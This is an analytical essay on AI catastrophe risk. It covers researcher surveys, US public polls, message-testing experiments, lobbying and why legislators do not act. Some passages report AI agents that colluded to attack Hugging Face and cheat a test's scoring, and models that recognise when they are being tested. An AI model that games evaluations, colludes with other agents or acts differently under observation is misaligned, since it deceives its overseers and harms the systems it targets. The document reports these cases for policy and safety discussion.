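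Disagreement of this kind is a reason to be less confident, but it doesn't justify acting as if the sceptics were right. Suppose one group of experts puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, another puts it near zero, and an outsider cannot tell which group is right. If a precaution is worth taking once the chance of catastrophe reaches 2%, the outsider should skip it only if they are more than 80% sure the sceptics are right. If a much costlier measure is worth taking only at 20%, the dispute doesn't matter, because even the alarmed group's estimate is too low to justify it.

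### Surveys of AI researchers

The views of famous researchers cannot show how opinion divides across the field. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* went to people who had published at leading conferences and in leading journals. Katja Grace, Richard Korzekwa and their colleagues reported that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on how they asked the question. Nearly half of those who thought a good outcome more likely than a bad one still put the chance of an extremely bad one at 5% or more.

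The group ran its next survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the main results. O'Donovan and colleagues, at University College London, instead asked researchers to describe their greatest worry in their own words. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a poll of a much smaller group, which the news site Cybernews ran in October 2026. Severin Field's 2025 survey examined why experts disagree.

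| Survey | Who answered | What they answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | 2,778 researchers, about one in seven of those invited | Probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 after screening; 10% of 19,874 invitations brought a reply | The same | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
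| O’Donovan and colleagues, June–July 2024 | 4,260 researchers; 7.6% of 99,516 invited began the survey | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3.4% named existential risk |
| Field, 2025 | 111 AI experts | Should technical researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | 78% agreed |
| Cybernews, October 2026 | 103 researchers | Is a self-improving system plausibly a major risk to humanity within five years? | 30% "very", 33% "somewhat" |

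The doubling of the AI Impacts median from 5% to 10% is less dramatic than it looks. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move the median that far. The mean rose only about two points.

Low response rates are a more serious problem, because nobody knows whether worried researchers were more likely to reply. In 2023 AI Impacts found that most groups of researchers had replied at similar rates, but it could not check the opinions of those who didn't reply. At least one, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined because he thought the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He noted that some questions told respondents to assume that someone would eventually build a machine better than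 people at every task. The extinction question in the table does not include this assumption, but it does introduce the idea of extinction to people who might not have raised it themselves.

Self-selection can have a very large effect on survey results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave an average answer of 50.5% to a version of the extinction question. AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading conferences, and their answers were far lower. Still, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered some version of the question in December 2024 gave at least 10%. That is about 760 people, or just under 4% of everyone AI Impacts had invited, and nobody knows what those who didn't answer think.

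Field found that experts fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and another that saw it as an agent people may not be able to control. Differences in knowledge may partly explain the split. Only 21% of the experts had heard of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that almost any goal gives a system a reason to seek resources and avoid shutdown, and the least worried experts tended to know least about such ideas. Learning the arguments may convince people, but people who are already worried are also more likely to read about them, and a survey of 111 people cannot separate the two explanations.

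### Why "half say 10%" and "3% are most worried" are both true

Campaigners quote the AI Impacts finding that half of researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction or something comparable, while sceptics quote O'Donovan and colleagues' finding that about 3% name existential risk as their main worry. Both findings could be true of the same group, because a researcher might put the chance of catastrophe at 10% but consider a flood of false information almost certain and name that as their main worry.

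In the December 2024 survey, about half of the respondents gave the worst outcomes at least a 10% chance. But when AI Impacts asked which scenarios over the next thirty years deserved substantial or extreme concern, 83% chose AI making false information easier to spread, and only 46% chose a powerful AI with badly set goals. Respondents were also divided on the pace of development, with 34% preferring it faster and 34% slower.

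The figure of 3% also depends on how the London team sorted the answers. They read 3,718 replies and put them into about fifty categories. Existential risk (3.4%) was separate from "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%). Together these five categories cover at most 12% of replies, since one reply could fall into several. That is still a minority, but even the largest category, malicious use, accounted for only 10.6%.

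O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for probabilities at all, because a single figure hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. Asking people only for their greatest worry also hides how seriously they take their other worries. A probability is more useful than a greatest worry for deciding whether to take a precaution, provided that researchers can judge it. A government deciding which problems to work on first would also want to know what researchers see going wrong already.

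Definitions can also make identical percentages mean very different things. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) consulted 272 experts in a Delphi study, in which people answer in rounds and can revise their judgements after seeing those of others. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports a figure from what appears to be the same study, a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years if there are no further safeguards. In that study, a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A cyberattack could cause losses that large without killing anyone, so the figure is not comparable to Hinton's 10% for the death of all humans.

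### Whether builders of AI are the right experts

People who make the last argument accept that the researchers are honest but doubt that their expertise extends to predicting a catastrophe. Building an AI system takes knowledge of mathematics, software and training methods. Predicting a catastrophe also takes knowledge of how governments respond to danger, how quickly businesses adopt new tools and how rival states behave. Technical skill does not bring this other knowledge, so in their view a prize for work on neural networks gives nobody special authority on the survival of humanity.

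AI researchers' own answers give some reason to doubt their forecasts. In December 2024, respondents to the AI Impacts survey gave a middle estimate of 2042 for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for when every occupation could be automated. The team that ran the survey could not fully explain the gap. According to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Hinton said of the chance of extinction that "nobody knows how to estimate it", but still thought 10% reasonable.

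The best reply is to separate the warning's claims and ask who is in a position to know about each. AI developers are clearly the right people to ask about several of them.

Hubinger, whose job is to work on making superintelligence safe, wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", as quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. The admission is more credible because a company gains little by saying this about its own product. But it does not follow that a superintelligence would be hostile, or that nobody will find a way to make one safe before one exists.

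Developers also know how current models behave during tests. Coxon told Mills that models often recognise that they are being tested and reason about it, and that staff now treat this as "just a daily fact". If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, developers learn less from a good result about how it will act elsewhere.

Outsiders can sometimes check what AI builders say about past events. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. According to SMARTmania, they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that around 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat on it. Readers can accept these findings even if they distrust OpenAI, Anthropic and everyone who has resigned from them.

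AI developers who warn about the technology are often less alarmed by today's systems than headlines about their warnings suggest. Coxon and Hubinger both said that current models cannot cause extinction. They fear later systems that improve themselves faster than people can supervise them, which they know less about. They can report how much of their own research AI already does, but they can only forecast whether this will lead to a superintelligence, and LeCun, who has also built AI systems for decades, disagrees with their forecast.

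Warnings that AI could cause extinction depend partly on predictions about human behaviour, into which engineers have no special insight. An AI system could cause extinction only if companies deployed it widely or failed to contain it, and if governments reacted too late or not at all. But the same objection applies equally to experts who are reassuring. LeCun is also predicting human behaviour when he expects companies to build in adequate limits, as are Narayanan and Kapoor when they expect organisations to adopt AI slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor support their forecast with the history of earlier technologies, which is more relevant evidence than programming skill, though it may not apply to a technology that can do research on its own.

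Some people with political expertise are also worried. In September 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reported on a survey of American national security professionals, including former senior officials and retired generals and admirals. A majority put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. Most respondents do not build AI and have no product to advertise. But the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, supported the survey, and critics who distrust the safety movement's funding would say this matters.

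## How the public receives warnings about AI

Most Americans share the experts' worries about AI, despite doubts about the experts themselves. In polls taken since September 2026, large majorities say they are concerned that AI could threaten human survival and want the government to keep it under human control. The public has therefore not ignored the warnings in the sense of never hearing or never believing them. The warnings have had less effect on *salience*, which is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues; someone can be worried about AI and still vote based on the cost of living.

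### Concern about AI and about extinction

In April 2025 the Pew Research Center published a survey of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 U.S.-based AI experts found through AI conferences. The public was much more pessimistic than the experts. Only 17% of adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, compared with 56% of experts. Similarly, 51% of adults felt more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life, compared with 15% of experts. But Pew asked about AI in general, so people could have answered pessimistically because they feared for their jobs, without having thought about extinction.

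After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Dario Amodei called for slower progress, several pollsters asked directly about the gravest dangers. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported one poll on 16 September, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported another on 18 September. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed at the end of the month. In October, ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported a survey run with the Washington Post and Ipsos.

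| Poll | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Concerned about a potential threat to human survival | 73% |
| The Express Tribune, September | At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | About two-thirds |
| CBS News, September | Worried that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most |
| ABC News, October | A high risk of human extinction | 33% |

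These results conflict less than they seem to. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could truthfully say they are concerned and call the risk moderate but not high. The headline *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) also overstates the Politico poll it describes. Most people in that poll thought AI could destroy humanity, but people can believe something is possible without being terrified of it.

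Extinction also ranks well below other fears about AI. In the ABC News poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that many jobs would disappear, 62% that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions, and 54% that inequality would grow. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI threatening humanity.

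It is harder to say whether the warnings caused this concern. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to communicate AI risk, reports that polls in 2023 and 2025 already found about 60% of people concerned about losing control of AI. The 73% in September 2026 looks like an increase, but the questions differed, so the change may be due to wording rather than opinion.

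### Support for rules

Most Americans also want more regulation. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late-September survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research institute. In it, 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said too quickly. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

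Poll questions about AI are easy to agree with when they don't mention a downside. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, cites a finding from a better test: four in five Americans, and almost 80% of Republicans, want to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development. But most respondents would not notice slower development, so a question about higher taxes or losing useful products would better measure how firm the support is.

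People can want rules for AI without wanting every measure that experts have proposed. CBS News found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it, which is closer to Amodei's proposal for a slower pace than to a long halt. This finding doesn't show what people think of a ban on superintelligence, which would leave most existing AI alone.

Experts and the public agree more about regulation than about AI itself. In Pew's surveys, 58% of adults and 56% of experts feared that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI. But many voters who want rules have no obvious party to vote for. Labow reports that 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

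### What voters meant in the midterm elections

Before 2026 there was good evidence that AI was a low priority for the public. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach and one of his co-authors work, surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI as less important than war, climate change, mental health, unemployment and other problems.

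The elections of November 2026 seemed to overturn this. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that in an NBC exit poll, 23% of voters said data centres were "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. A month earlier, only 3% of voters in an NBC poll had called AI data centres the country's most important issue. *It was a data center election after all* (2026), a commentary in the libertarian magazine Reason, rightly argues that the two figures are compatible. The October question allowed only one answer, while the exit poll let voters call any number of issues crucial. A voter could put the cost of living first and still hold a new data centre against the politicians who had welcomed it.

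Accounts of the exit poll also differ on what voters were judging. Reason describes the item as "AI data centers". Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's note, has "AI and data centers", as does The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. If Reason's wording is correct, the 56% concerns only data centers. Under the other wording, it also includes people who care about AI for other reasons, though we can't tell from the figure what those reasons are.

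The best evidence on motives comes from a survey of 1,000 adults in August 2026, which the researchers who ran it describe in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). They found that 65% opposed having a data centre in their community, and they asked people to explain why in their own words:

- 28% mentioned damage to the environment, such as the use of scarce water.
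- 15% mentioned their quality of life, including noise.
- 13% expressed a general distrust of AI and its industry.
- 10% mentioned higher utility bills.

Only the third group could include many people who were thinking about catastrophe, and many of its members probably were not. One member wanted AI "proven safe" before companies deployed it on a massive scale, but "safe" could mean free from almost any kind of harm.

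Reason calls electricity prices voters' primary concern about data centres, but in the national August survey almost three times as many people brought up the environment as brought up electricity prices. Bills may matter more in some places than in the country as a whole. A year before the midterms, Georgia voters removed two Republicans from the commission that regulates utilities, after Georgia Power had raised its charges six times in two years, to about $175 a month for a typical home (Broadband Breakfast, *Voters’ Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers*, 2025). The vote came long before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so that attack cannot explain the voters' anger.

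Jobs barely appear in the reasons that the August researchers published, although campaigners often mention them. Brendan Steinhauser runs the Alliance for Secure AI, so he has an interest in reading the result as support for AI safety. He told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represent the rising price of energy and voters' fear that AI will replace them and take their livelihoods. The exit poll partly supports him. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters thought AI did more harm than good and that these voters opposed having a data centre in their community, while those who thought AI would help society were more open to one. Fear of AI may lead people to object to data centres, but some people may have come to dislike AI because of a data centre near them.

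Voters also approved nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures restricting data centres. The results are firm evidence of their views on construction, but none of the measures concerned the testing or control of frontier models. Nor do the results show that data centres were a good campaign theme. Reason notes that Democrats who featured data centres in advertisements tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't, perhaps because Republicans had turned against data centres too.

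Wiblin, who wants strong regulation of frontier AI, estimates that AI was the fourth or fifth most important cause of the vote against the Republicans. That seems plausible for AI as a whole. If the August answers are a reliable guide, fear of catastrophe was only a small part of this, though the researchers collected them before Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay. An exit poll with separate questions about bills, jobs and loss of control could have shown how much each mattered.

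### The psychology of a danger without precedent

Psychologists have several explanations of why people might not take an unprecedented danger seriously. Since most people say they are concerned about AI, these explanations are more useful for understanding why people rarely think about AI catastrophe than why they might not believe in it. Most of the evidence comes from studies of other risks.

People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can recall an example, a habit Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the *availability heuristic* in 1973. The economist Justin Gallagher found that more American households bought flood insurance after a flood, and that the increase wore off over about nine years, although the underlying danger had hardly changed. Nobody can recall an AI catastrophe, so one may seem unlikely. This is the public's version of what Richard Clarke calls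 initial occurrence syndrome. Search data collected by Trippenbach and colleagues provide some evidence that the heuristic applies to AI. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley Park summit, then rose in August 2025, when the press reported on young people who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. The timing fits the theory well, but it doesn't prove that the reports caused the rise.

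*Psychological distance* is the sense that something will happen far away, much later, to other people or probably not at all. Distant events seem more abstract and prompt less action. In a 2010 British survey, people who felt that climate change was close to them were generally more concerned about it. But experiments that tried to make climate change feel closer have had mixed results, so distance may partly result from low concern rather than cause it. Trippenbach and colleagues add the *self-reference effect*, the finding that people remember information better when they relate it to themselves. They argue that it applies to AI, but the original finding was only about memory, and people can remember a message without acting on it.

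Third, people's reactions do not grow in proportion to the size of a loss. In an American study from the early 1990s, people would pay about $80 to save 2,000 birds from oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. In 2019, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested something closer to AI warnings, with 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. Respondents wanted to prevent human extinction, but most did not think it uniquely bad compared with a disaster that killed 80% of humanity. More did when prompted to consider the long-term future. The study was about extinction in general, so it bears on AI only by analogy. It suggests that campaigners gain less than they might expect by warning of "the end of humanity" instead of "a terrible disaster".

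Science fiction may give people the wrong picture of losing control of AI. Trippenbach and colleagues worry that *The Matrix* and *Terminator* make the danger sound like a film plot. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who took part in the AP-NORC survey, brought up *Terminator* when the Los Angeles Times asked him about AI. "People relate to that," he said, before adding that he could do nothing to control where AI was going. His main worry was self-driving trucks. Theusch is only one man, and he didn't treat the film as a reason for disbelief, but his resignation would be as much of a problem for campaigners as scorn. Trippenbach's team credits *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, with changing opinion, and says it differed from the AI films because its audience remembered Hiroshima and the bombed cities of the Second World War. The team's paper includes no experiment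 on whether films make people more or less willing to believe warnings about AI.

People may also judge future systems by the chatbot they use today. Someone who has just watched a chatbot get a simple fact wrong will find it hard to imagine it taking over the world. Coxon and Evan Hubinger agree that current models couldn't, but the warnings are about later ones. Experiments since the 1970s have found that people badly underestimate exponential growth, even when they have seen the first few numbers, and Trippenbach and colleagues think this makes rapid progress in AI feel unrealistic. Their argument applies a bias found in number puzzles to AI, and assumes that AI will keep improving exponentially, which forecasters dispute. People also may not simply generalise from their own use. In the ABC News poll, half of Americans said AI was good for them personally, but only 42% said it was good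 for society.

Trippenbach's team gives considerable weight to another explanation, that people defend themselves against reminders of death by dismissing the message. This idea comes from *terror management theory*, which psychologists developed in the 1980s. In 2022, a group of laboratories published a large joint attempt to repeat one of the theory's classic experiments and found no effect, so it would be unwise to plan a campaign around this explanation.

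### Experiments on messages about AI

Critics such as the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril say that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits. They then said how concerned they were about various harms.

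The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms such as bias and false information. People worried more about the present harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read. These results are strong evidence against the idea that individuals have a fixed amount of worry to distribute. But the experiments measured only what people said just after reading a few headlines. They didn't test whether newspapers give less space to discrimination when they cover extinction, or whether a minister who sets up an AI safety institute then neglects data protection. Kayser-Bril's complaint was mostly about politicians, whose behavior the experiments didn't measure.

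In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked which messages would make people most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting their representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and showed them to 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling, so they couldn't rate every message highly.

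On average, messages about jobs appealed to people most, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, while people more often rejected those about inequality, mental health and existential risk. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second to last in most groups, though 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth of six.

Trippenbach's team concludes that existential risk is "not an effective theme" for engaging the public, but the experiment can't establish this because it ranked the messages against one another, and one has to come last even if they all work. The study also had no comparison group that read nothing, and it didn't track whether participants signed or wrote anything. With three messages per theme, a single badly written one can distort the average, as happened with mental health. The team's focus groups also cast some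 doubt on the winning theme. Participants cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected them with politics, because they often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

The two studies are compatible. Hoes and Gilardi found that a message about extinction changes how much people worry about extinction, while Trippenbach's team found that people consider other messages more compelling. Both studies were finished before the events of 2026, and an attack by real AI agents could make the same messages more persuasive.

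Campaigners might instead tell people what experts think, an approach researchers have tested extensively on climate change. A 2024 paper reported an experiment with more than 10,000 participants in 27 countries. People who read that 97% of climate scientists agree on human-caused warming substantially corrected their estimates of the consensus. Their own beliefs and worry changed only slightly, and their support for public action did not directly increase. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages about AI, including some that appealed to consensus. For jobs and children, messages that stated the risk plainly did better.

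Experts agree on little about AI catastrophe, and any consensus message would have to make that clear. In the AI Impacts surveys, about half of those who replied saw at least a 10% chance of the worst outcomes, which is too little agreement to support a claim like "97% of scientists agree". Telling people that "experts agree that AI could kill us all" would mislead them about how much experts disagree.

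### Whether to talk about extinction

Trippenbach's team advises campaigners to talk about jobs and children, expecting this to make AI more salient and so create demand for rules that would also reduce the larger risks. The data-centre vote partly supports this, since a local and visible grievance raised AI's political standing more in a year than the open letters had in three. But rules that address one concern may not help with another. Banning data centres in an Ohio county does not change the models, and analysts quoted by The Free Press Journal thought the projects might simply move to other states. Protecting children from chatbots is worthwhile in itself but would do little to stop a more capable system from escaping its developers' control.

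Wiblin expects a more direct message to win. He thinks that after another shocking incident, the better-informed campaigners will rally around the slogan "ban superintelligence" because it is simple and describes the policy they want. In polls, a third of Americans already see a high risk of extinction, which is a minority but far more people than most campaigns begin with. But if no such incident happens soon, the public may come to see the slogan as another false alarm.

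A researcher who mainly fears extinction but talks in public only about jobs, because that message polls better, is hiding the reason for the campaign, and people who find out may trust the next warning less. Someone who believes both harms are real can talk about both, and Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that this needn't reduce support for either cause by much.

None of these experiments is evidence about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. A message about extinction could be true even if it came last in every test. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that vivid reports of a teenager's suicide lead people to think such deaths are more common than they may be, yet they recommend using such stories regardless of how common the harm is. That may be effective campaigning, but it leaves the public with a worse estimate of the danger. Most of the 73% who are concerned about human survival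 know only what they have heard about AI from experts and the press, so a government that has already weighed the experts' warnings should not count the public's agreement as further evidence that the warnings are right.

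## Why politicians who have heard the warnings often do not act

Many legislators know little about AI, but ignorance only partly explains why they don't act on warnings. Several politicians who had the danger from AI explained to them in 2026 still rejected or postponed measures against it, for reasons that better briefings would not have changed.

### What legislators know

ControlAI, a British campaign for AI regulation, has published an account of what legislators know about AI. Its adviser Leticia García Martínez and her colleagues briefed more than 70 parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. About a third sat in the Commons, a third in the Lords and a third in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. García Martínez estimated that 80% to 85% were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple jobs such as drafting speeches. One staff member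 told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". An MP usually has three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, and some peers have none. One parliamentarian who had just heard about the risks replied that a company's board would stop any system that was too dangerous.

At these meetings, ControlAI sought support for a short statement that cites the 2023 warning about extinction and calls for binding rules on the most powerful systems. Staff and MPs who saw an early version said nobody would sign a statement that mentioned extinction, but one in three of the parliamentarians in this first phase did. García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that by February 2026 the campaign had held 140 introductory briefings, 126 of them with parliamentarians in person, and had more than 100 supporters. She found that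 recruiting became easier after the first 40 or 50, because supporters introduced their colleagues.

These are a campaign's own figures, and they cover only parliamentarians who had agreed to a meeting about the dangers of AI. Those who declined may be less willing to sign. The results do show that many politicians had barely come across the warning before the meeting, so they had not rejected it.

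The fullest assessment of the campaign's effect comes from Effective Altruism Forum user lgonza and a co-author. They are not independent, since both belong to a group that works with ControlAI, and ControlAI commented on their draft. They counted 125 supporters by May 2026, sixteen months into the campaign, and compared it with eight others in Britain. It had recruited about twice as fast as Zero Hour, a climate campaign that took five and a half years to win over 246 parliamentarians.

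The comparison is less favourable to ControlAI if it covers only MPs. About 46 MPs supported ControlAI's campaign, while the People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on the European Union, signed up 87 in about a year. The People's Pledge had famous backers and a sympathetic press, so ControlAI's result is still impressive for a small group with no contacts. ControlAI's campaign has not yet produced a law. Its supporters have held two debates in the Lords, and eleven MPs backed an amendment that would let a minister shut down AI systems in an emergency, but the Commons had not considered it when the assessment appeared.

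### An experiment with state legislators

ControlAI met only willing listeners, but an experiment by two political scientists avoids that problem. In late 2021 they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices in the United States, assigning the messages at random (Schiff and Schiff, 2023, *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*). Some offices received a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition. Others received expert information with a fact sheet, and a control group received only background on the think tank. Some messages stressed economic competition and others ethics. The researchers then counted how many offices clicked on the links, signed up for a webinar or attended it.

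Compared with the control message, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. The two were about equally effective, and whether the message was about ethics or competition made no difference. Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI responded more, as did offices in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions. Schiff and Schiff consider the latter a dilemma because the legislatures that most need information are the hardest to reach.

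The gains are relative and may be small in absolute terms. If 3% of offices had responded to the control message, a 34% gain would bring the figure to 4%. The experiment also measured clicks and webinar attendance rather than votes. The emails went out a year before ChatGPT's release, and the examples the researchers describe are about present harms and competition with China, so we cannot infer from the experiment how legislators respond to a warning of catastrophe.

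Legislators also don't need to become experts before they act. Eric McDaniel, a congressional reporter for the American broadcaster NPR, says in *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI* (2026) that nobody argues the Speaker of the House must know how to build a nuclear bomb before Congress can regulate one. Legislators have to decide which outcomes are unacceptable, choose advisers and give a regulator its powers. Many of them could do that for AI now, so the question is what they would gain or lose by acting.

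### Costs now and benefits later

In a 2009 study of American counties between 1988 and 2004, the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that voters in presidential elections rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation. The researchers estimated that a dollar of preparation prevented about fifteen dollars of later damage. Politicians who follow these incentives will prepare too little, even if they understand the danger.

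In the earlier invented example, a precaution is worth taking once the chance of disaster exceeds 2%. Suppose voters blame the politician for the whole cost but give credit for only a quarter of the benefit, because most of it comes after the next election or consists of preventing a disaster that nobody sees. The politician's own threshold for acting then rises to 8%. At a 5% chance, the precaution would benefit the public but hurt the politician.

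Voters can learn what flood preparation is worth because floods recur, but nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe. In another respect, the incentives to act are better for AI. Most Americans say they want rules for it, so a politician can win credit for passing a law before anyone knows whether it works. This favours laws that are easy to explain and cost little, such as a requirement for an off switch, over a well-funded regulator whose successes voters would never notice.

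### Lobbying and campaign money

The companies that would bear the cost of regulation have far more access to politicians than the people who warn about AI. In Britain, lgonza and a co-author examined ministers' published meetings between the last quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025. AI companies and their allies had at least 314 AI-related meetings with ministers at the technology department, about five a week, and ministers there heard almost nine industry voices for every one from outside the industry. The campaign group ControlAI had no meetings with ministers at that department and was mostly persuading backbenchers. Ministers have good reasons to meet companies they may regulate, and a count of meetings does not show what anyone decided.

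In the United States, Amazon had 126 federal lobbyists in 2024, Alphabet 90, Meta 65 and OpenAI 18, according to a count that García Martínez quotes from another campaigner. Many of these lobbyists presumably worked on other subjects, such as tax and competition law. García Martínez also cites a New York Times report that technology companies and investors were preparing to spend up to $200 million through two political committees on the 2026 midterm elections. According to *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, the industry's groups were spending tens of millions by September, but mostly in one-sided races, and some had backed opposing candidates. The report gives little reason to think the money changed many results. The spending could still influence legislators who want to avoid becoming targets, though that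 is very hard to measure.

Technology executives may influence policy more by calling the president than by advertising. Michael Garcia, a policy official at the federal cybersecurity agency until June 2026, said that executives had called the president to complain about planned policies, which the administration then changed or dropped. In *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, Sanger and Volz quote him describing "a fear of getting ahead of the president" among officials who wanted to do more about safety.

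Companies can also lobby for a law that requires little of them. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft was much weaker than a bill already before the House and might even have made it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Six weeks later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an outline of much stricter rules, so legislators had two different indications of what the company would accept. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, the outline's proposals include government power to block unsafe models and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor.

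Lobbyists sometimes lose, as when the Senate rejected a ban on state AI laws in 2025. In May 2026 the trade group CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it, Broadband Breakfast reports. Tech companies have had more success when the White House supported them.

### The fear of losing to China

Politicians who oppose limits on AI often cite China. In September 2026 Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said that a moratorium would cost the United States "our edge to China". In its strongest form, the argument does not deny the danger of AI:

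1. The country with the most capable AI may gain a large military and economic advantage. If AI can speed up AI research, even a short lead could become permanent.
2. If the United States slows down alone, Chinese developers will continue, so the danger of losing control of AI will remain.
3. Neither government can reliably check whether the other is keeping a promise to slow down.
4. Slowing down alone would therefore leave Americans with the same danger and put an authoritarian rival in the lead, perhaps one that takes less care.

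Amodei accepts much of this. In the essay that Common Dreams describes, he rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", though he still wants American companies to slow down.

Sanger and Volz describe the rivalry as a "prisoner's dilemma", a situation in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Whether this is the right description depends on how great the danger is. Suppose a catastrophe would cost each country 100, leading the race is worth 10, and falling behind costs 10. Suppose also that one racing country creates the whole danger, and a second adds nothing to it. With these invented numbers, one country's average gain or loss is as follows:

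| What the two countries do | If the danger is 5% | If the danger is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 0 | 0 |
| This country races, its rival slows down | +5 | −10 |
| This country slows down, its rival races | −15 | −30 |
| Both race | −5 | −20 |

At a 5% risk of catastrophe, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both countries race and end up worse off than if both had slowed down. At 20%, a country should race only if it expects its rival to race. If it trusts the rival to slow down, it should slow down too, so neither gains by breaking an agreement. The threshold is 10%, the value of the lead divided by the harm from a catastrophe. A politician who thinks the risk is small therefore has a reason to race whatever the rival does, while one who thinks it is large should try hard to reach an agreement that both sides can check.

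The example is favourable to the argument about China because it assumes that a second country joining the race adds no danger. If competition makes both countries careless, one of them can reduce the risk by slowing down alone.

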